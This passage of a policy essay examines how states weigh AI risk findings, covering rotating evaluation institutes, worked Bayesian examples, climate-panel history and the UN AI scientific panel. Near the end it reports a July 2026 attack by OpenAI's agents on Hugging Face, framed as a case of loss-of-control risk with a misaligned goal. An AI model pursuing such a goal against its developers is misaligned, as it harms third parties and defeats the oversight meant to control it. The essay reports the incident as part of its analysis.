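The most serious drawback of rotation is that institutes differ in skill. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an experienced institute has an 80% chance of finding a dangerous ability and a new one has 40%. If their successes are independent, one of each would find it 88% of the time, better than the experienced institute alone, but two new ones would find it only 64% of the time. Real teams tend to miss the same things, so the gain from pairing them would be smaller. Still, rotation improves detection when it adds a tester and worsens it when it replaces the best one. The secretariat could prevent this by making sure that at least one of the two institutes has a record of top grades. Britain would then serve more often than its turn, at least at first.

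Rotation also breaks continuity. The UK AISI can show how fast models are improving because it has kept its tasks and token limits constant for comparison. Changing the lead for every model would end that series of comparable results, unless the shared task stayed the same and the secretariat kept the logs. Institutes would also get little practice. With six models a year and two places on each, nine institutes would each get about four turns every three years, and would have to practise on released models in between.

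States would probably trade favours differently than they do in the FATF. Few of these states have a frontier developer, so a lenient review could seldom be returned with another. A government might instead hope for a data centre or an export licence in return. The blind draw and the published logs would help prevent this, but institutes would also need a legal right to publish without a minister's approval.

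The added security risk seems small. If each turn lasted eight weeks, institutes filling the twelve places a year would hold hazardous material for a total of 96 weeks, slightly less than two permanent institutes would. The larger problem is that, after a few years, staff in nine countries would remember which attacks defeat the developers' safeguards.

Rotating assessors does not give anyone access to closed models, but the Network could start now with open-weight ones. It could run a first round on a model such as Kimi K3.1 Pro to learn how often two qualified institutes disagree, before the results affect any company's release.

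## Do states accept risk findings more readily when their own experts took part?

Suppose a government thinks there is a 20% chance that a new model can take over a bank's network without human help, and a leading power then announces that the model can. The more often that power would say the same about a harmless model, the less the government should change its estimate.

### What a second opinion is worth

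Suppose 20 of 100 such models are dangerous. The leading power issues warnings about 90% of the dangerous models and 60% of the safe ones, perhaps because it wants foreign customers to avoid a rival's products. That makes 18 correct warnings and 48 false ones. Since only 18 of the 66 warnings are correct, a warning should raise the government's estimate that a model is dangerous from 20% to about 27%.

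Suppose an independent evaluator warns about 80% of dangerous models and 10% of harmless ones. Among 100 models, 20 of them dangerous, it gives 16 correct warnings and 8 false ones, so a warning raises the probability that a model is dangerous from 20% to 67%. The evaluator misses more dangerous models than the leading power does, but its warnings are stronger evidence of danger because it seldom warns about harmless models.

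If the leading power and the evaluator make their mistakes independently, they will both warn about an average of 14.4 dangerous models and 4.8 harmless ones, so two warnings raise the probability that a model is dangerous to 75%. Bayes' rule gives the same answer. The starting odds of danger are 1 to 4. The leading power's warning multiplies them by 0.9/0.6, or 1.5, and the evaluator's by 0.8/0.1, or 8, which makes 3 to 1.

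| Leading power | Independent evaluator | Chance that the danger is real |
|---|---|---|
| Warns | Warns | 75% |
| Warns | Finds nothing | 8% |
| Finds nothing | Warns | 33% |
| Finds nothing | Finds nothing | 1% |

When the leading power warns and a competent evaluator finds nothing, the government should believe the warning much less than it did before. A government without an evaluator can't tell this case from the one above it, so it has to put the probability that the warning is true at 27% in both.

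The same power may instead warn too rarely about its own companies' models. If it warned about only half of the dangerous ones and 5% of the harmless ones, a warning would raise the belief that a model is dangerous to 71%, while silence would lower it only to 12%. So an American warning about an American model deserves more weight than an American warning about a Chinese one, and American reassurance about an American model deserves little weight.

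### Borrowed evidence

An evaluator that uses the leading power's tasks or logs also inherits some of its mistakes. Suppose the evaluator repeats the leading power's verdict in some share of cases and runs its own tests in the rest.

| Share of verdicts the evaluator repeats | Belief when both warn |
|---|---|
| None | 75% |
| 10% | 62% |
| 25% | 50% |
| 50% | 38% |
| All | 27% |

Belief falls quickly because the second opinion is useful mainly for catching false alarms. An evaluator that works independently backs up 10% of the leading power's false warnings. If it repeats the leading power's verdict one time in ten, it backs up 19% of them.

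A state's expert can also help by watching how the leading power runs its tests, without producing a second result. If the expert reports that the testers were careful, the government might cut its estimate of their false-alarm rate from 60% to 20%, and the same warning would raise its belief in the risk from 20% to 53%. If the expert saw them discard inconvenient runs, the government might decide they would have warned 90% of the time whether or not the risk was real, and its belief should stay at 20%. But the host can choose what a visitor sees, and an expert shown only careful work would make the government too trusting.

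Governments ought to reason this way. Most of the historical evidence on whether they do concerns the environment.

### Credibility, salience and legitimacy

The best-known theory, from the 2003 paper *Knowledge systems for sustainable development* by Cash, Clark and colleagues, is that scientific advice is more likely to lead to action when it is credible, salient and legitimate at once. Advice is credible if its evidence and reasoning are technically sound, and salient if it answers a question the decision-makers have. It is legitimate if they believe that the people who produced it treated different interests and views fairly.

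The calculation above covers only credibility. A Kenyan ministry might believe every number in a cyber evaluation and still disregard it, because the test simulated an American corporate network and Kenyans mostly bank by phone. The ministry might also object that nobody from Africa helped choose which dangers to test.

The three qualities can conflict. Adding reviewers from more countries makes a report more legitimate but slower to produce, and a late report on an AI model is less useful. Cash and colleagues also found that different audiences understand the qualities differently, in cases that included American water management, El Niño forecasts in southern Africa and the Pacific, and North Atlantic fisheries. Many of the people in such cases are farmers, fishers and local managers, though some are officials. The cases make it plausible that fair procedures matter to ministries too, but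 they can't show how much, because nobody compared the same advice with and without outside participants.

IT-Online's *UN calls for safe and inclusive AI that benefits all* (2026) reports that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first in the UN's consultations on AI, which drew more than 1,500 written submissions. Most other groups put safety first. This is some evidence of what matters most to governments, though those that wrote in may not be typical. Still, a report on how models escape human control will reach many officials who had asked for capacity-building instead.

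### Emissions accounts and rice fields

In 1990 the World Resources Institute, a research organisation in Washington, published greenhouse-gas accounts that placed Brazil, China and India among the largest emitters. The next year Anil Agarwal and Sunita Narain of the Centre for Science and Environment, a research and campaign group in Delhi, attacked the accounts in a pamphlet. According to an essay in Down To Earth, a magazine Agarwal founded, they called the accounts environmental colonialism and distinguished "luxury" emissions from "survival" emissions.

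Much of the dispute was about oceans and forests, which absorb part of what humanity emits. The institute divided this natural absorption among countries in proportion to their emissions, so a country that polluted more got a larger share. Agarwal and Narain divided it by population. The difference is easy to see with two invented countries that together emit 1,200 million tonnes, of which nature absorbs 600 million:

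| | Rich country | Poor country |
|---|---|---|
| Population | 100 million | 900 million |
| Emissions | 900 million tonnes | 300 million tonnes |
| Left over, if absorption follows emissions | 450 million tonnes | 150 million tonnes |
| Left over, if absorption follows population | 840 million tonnes | None |

The poor country is responsible for a quarter of the problem under the first method and for none of it under the second. Both sides could accept every measurement in the table and still disagree, so better instruments would not settle the matter. AI evaluators face a similar choice when they turn a test score into a risk finding, because they have to decide whose networks and which harms count.

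The two authors worked for a private organisation, so the episode does not show directly how a government responds. But India's negotiators made the same per-person argument, which Indian experts had worked out for them, in the talks that led to the 1992 climate convention.

Other parts of the accounts could be measured. The US Environmental Protection Agency had estimated that India's flooded rice fields gave off about 38 million tonnes of methane a year. In 1991 Indian government scientists measured the gas in fields across the country and estimated about 4 million tonnes. India had reason to want a low number, but it had published measurements that other scientists could check, and they largely accepted that the earlier estimate was far too high.

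Frank Biermann's *Big Science, Small Impacts -- in the South?* examines how international assessments have affected policy in India. It is one of the few studies of a government outside the rich world. It covers expert networks that present their work as the consensus of "international science". India is a demanding test because it has many scientists who can disagree.

### The climate panel

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), founded in 1988, has the longest record of trying to win states' acceptance of its findings by involving them in the work. It does no research of its own. Volunteer scientists review the published research in three working groups, and governments then approve the summary line by line.

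In the first assessment round of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, a Briton, a Soviet scientist and an American chaired the three working groups. From the second round on, each group had two chairs, one from a richer country and one from a poorer country. The British physicist John Houghton co-chaired the group on climate science with Luiz Gylvan Meira Filho of Brazil. Authorship changed more slowly. Developing countries and the former communist economies supplied 37% of authors for the fifth report and 44% of those chosen in 2018 for the sixth.

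Nearly every government now accepts the panel's central findings, at least on paper. Participation may have helped, but over the same decades the evidence also grew much stronger and the world got warmer. There is no rival panel without paired chairs to compare it with. Line-by-line approval probably binds governments more than the choice of chairs does, because a delegation that has agreed to a sentence can't easily call it foreign propaganda.

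A dispute over Himalayan glaciers suggests that having a compatriot in a senior post matters less to a state than what its experts at home say. In 2007 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change reported that the glaciers could disappear by 2035. Its chair at the time, Rajendra Pachauri, was Indian, but in November 2009 India's environment ministry published a paper by a retired government geologist, V. K. Raina, who found no sign of such a rapid retreat. Pachauri dismissed it as "voodoo science". Two months later the panel admitted that the 2035 date was poorly founded.

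India was right about the date, but Raina's document, which corrected it, also offered misplaced reassurance by calling it premature to blame global warming for abnormal glacier retreat. Satellite measurements have since shown that the region's glaciers lost ice about twice as fast after 2000 as in the previous quarter-century.

Broader participation can also win the support of some governments and lose that of others. Between 2003 and 2008, more than 400 scientists took part in an international assessment of farming science. Its organisers had designed it to be less dominated by rich countries than earlier assessments, and *The politics of global assessments* considers whether it actually let alternative voices in. Nearly 60 governments approved the result, many of them in developing countries. The United States, Canada and Australia, all large food exporters, had reservations, and the biotechnology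 companies had already walked out.

### Survey experiments

Researchers can isolate the effect of a fair procedure with a survey experiment, in which they describe the same organisation differently to randomly chosen groups. In 2019 the political scientists Lisa Dellmuth, Jan Aart Scholte and Jonas Tallberg published one conducted with the general public in four countries from different regions. They varied what they told people about how international organisations work and what they achieve. Both kinds of information affected how legitimate people thought the organisations were, though fewer qualities mattered for climate bodies than for economic ones.

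The result fits the theory, but it is weak evidence about governments. Respondents read a short description and have nothing at stake, while an official deciding whether to restrict an American model has to consider a minister, a trade relationship and perhaps a data-centre contract. Public opinion could still have a small influence, for example if an opposition party accused a government of following foreign orders and the government could answer that its own scientists had taken part.

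### Two global reports on AI

AI now has two bodies modelled loosely on the climate panel. The older one produces the International AI Safety Report, which came out of the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in Britain. Its second full edition appeared in February 2026. More than 100 experts contributed under Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and about 30 countries and international organisations nominated advisers. The edition's backers included Britain, China, the EU and several states with little AI industry. The United States backed the first edition but not this one, and its reasons are unclear.

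Participation can't explain why the United States refused to back the report when other countries did. American officials had commented on drafts, American universities employ many of the contributors, and no government has better access to the companies concerned. The American refusal looks political. The other governments' backing doesn't prove that they believed the findings either, since it required little of them and the report prescribes no policies. It would be stronger evidence if a government had changed a purchase or a regulation because of the report.

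The UN General Assembly created the newer body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), in 2025, and the panel published its first report in July 2026. The UN chose its 40 members from more than 2,600 candidates, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. They come from 37 countries, with two each from the United States, China and Germany and one from each of the others. Eight are African, whereas the International Network has only one African member. Bengio shares the chair with Maria Ressa, a journalist and Nobel Peace Prize winner from the Philippines, so this panel's chairs also come from one richer and one poorer country.

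Some panel members work outside the country they are listed under, so that country does not gain an expert at home. Hoda Heidari, listed under Iran, teaches at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh, and Adji Bousso Dieng, listed under Senegal, teaches at Princeton. They can bring knowledge of both countries to the panel, but a minister in Dakar can't call on Dieng the way one in London can call on the UK AISI. Members also serve in a personal capacity and have promised to take no instructions from governments.

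The UN General Assembly approved the AI panel's members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay voting against. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* quotes the American delegate calling the panel a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". Star Tribune's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* reports that American allies, Russia and China voted in favour. Ukraine abstained and complained that the Russian member had close links with Russian institutions, including a state-owned bank. Britain's delegate urged the members to publish their rules for handling evidence and disagreements.

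The vote is good evidence that governments want such a panel, but it took place months before the panel had found anything, so it is poor evidence that they will believe the panel's findings. Seventy-two of the 193 members cast no recorded vote.

### What the UN panel can add

The panel wrote its first report in about three months. Ressa told reporters that it included a finding only if there was broad scientific consensus, according to The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026), though no member had to endorse every point. Governments should give more weight to such a cautious body's warnings than to its silence. Suppose it warns about half of real dangers and only 2% of imaginary ones. A warning would then raise a government's estimate that a danger is real from 20% to 86%, while silence would lower it only to 11%. The panel's silence on military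 uses of AI carries no information, because the UN resolution excludes them from its mandate.

The panel reviews existing research and tests no models. Its members wrote that government experts mostly receive the test data that developers choose to share, and the panel faces the same limit. Much of what it knows about frontier models comes from companies, benchmark trackers and the International AI Safety Report. Bengio led both the panel and that report, and the panel cites the report for its claim that assurance of safety largely depends on developers' goodwill. A government that finds the same warning in both reports should not count it as two independent pieces of evidence, because the panel's report partly repeats the other.

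The panel can still make a finding more legitimate, and its members can judge how sound the original work was. Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network, a philanthropic investor, fund it, so neither leading power is paying for it. One member, Joëlle Barral, is an executive at Google DeepMind, which gives the panel technical knowledge but also an obvious conflict of interest.

The panel can also work quickly. On 21 September 2026, it published a brief on the July attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, 26 days after OpenAI and outside investigators released their reports. *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) says the incident combined three conditions that researchers had warned about: a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it. The panel's members concluded that stopping the attack gave no assurance that people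 could control more capable agents, but they did not predict a severe loss of control.

That separation lets a sceptical government accept the account of July without accepting any forecast. At the launch, Bengio also distinguished what scientists know about AI's risks from what they can only "plausibly" extrapolate, on which experts still disagree (The Straits Times, *UN AI experts warn against ‘apocalyptic’ rhetoric on risks*). Whether the brief changed any government's mind is unknown. The next annual report should be ready for a UN meeting in New York in May 2027, according to the panel's *Preliminary Report* page.

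### Expertise in the service of delay

Experts who help a state test a finding can also help it obstruct that finding more skilfully. Saudi Arabia sends well-briefed delegations to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change and has used them for decades to weaken conclusions that threaten oil exports. At the panel's 1995 meeting in Madrid, Saudi and Kuwaiti delegates fought the finding that people were already influencing the climate.

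In October 2018 governments approved, line by line, the summary of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's report on 1.5°C of warming. Two months later, at climate talks in Poland, four of the governments that had taken part in the approval (the United States, Russia, Saudi Arabia and Kuwait) blocked a text that would have "welcomed" the report.

Governments can also use inclusion as an argument for delay. From 2024 they argued at several sessions over when the panel should finish its seventh report. Most wanted it in time for the UN's 2028 review of climate action. China, India and Saudi Arabia were among those who wanted longer, partly because they said a rushed schedule would shut out scientists from poorer countries. The concern is reasonable, since those scientists often have less time and money for unpaid work, but a later report also benefits oil exporters such as Saudi Arabia.

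Governments could easily delay accepting findings about AI risk. Ten runs of a test prove little, so a statistician can raise a valid objection to almost any finding. A ministry trying to attract an American company could keep asking for more evidence until the model was obsolete, and every request would sound scientific. Governments without experts make other excuses, such as calling a warning foreign propaganda, but an expert's excuse is more persuasive to others.

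A government that objects in good faith can say in advance what result would change its mind, and it holds reassuring findings to the same standard as alarming ones. If it asks for 50 more runs of a cyber test, the other side can easily agree, because the runs would take days and cost about $6,000 at the rates given earlier. If the government then raises a new objection, it has shown that it was not objecting in good faith.

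Expert objections also have the advantage over crude ones that other people can check them. Indian scientists published their methane measurements and Raina published his glacier paper, so scientists elsewhere could work out which parts of each were right. That is some reason to prefer capable objectors to incapable ones, but it rests on a few cases, and Saudi Arabia's record counts against it.

### What success would look like

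Governments and institutes shouldn't measure success by how many states endorse a finding, because better evaluation can lead a state to endorse fewer. A government that accepted all 66 warnings from the leading power would be right 18 times. One that rejected them all would be right 48 times but would ignore every real danger. One that followed its independent evaluator would accept about 19 and reject about 47, and would be right about 58 times. Compared with accepting every warning, following the evaluator would lower the government's acceptance rate from 100% to 29% and raise its accuracy from 27% to 87%.

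The aim should therefore be for states to believe what the evidence supports, which includes rejecting a weak finding for good reasons. Sometimes they will have to stay undecided, as most governments did after the United States alleged that China had tested a nuclear weapon in 2020.

Accurate beliefs about a risk don't determine how a government should respond. The government that follows its evaluator still dismisses between three and four real dangers. If missing a real danger does more than 12 times as much harm as a false alarm, it would do better to act on every warning, including those it thinks are probably wrong. An attack on the banking system could easily do that much more harm than a false alarm. A ministry that puts the danger at 8% can cheaply have its banks patch their software and rehearse a shutdown, without banning a model its firms depend on.

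Nobody has tested whether taking part in AI evaluations helps governments tell true findings from false ones. The International Network could test this in its next joint exercise. Before publishing, it would show officials from participating and non-participating states the same ten claims about a set of models and ask how likely each was to be true. Four of the claims would be false, and the organisers would know which because they had trained the models themselves. Participation would have improved officials' judgement if those from participating states believed the true claims more than the other officials did and the false ones less, but it would only have made them more trusting if they believed all ten more.
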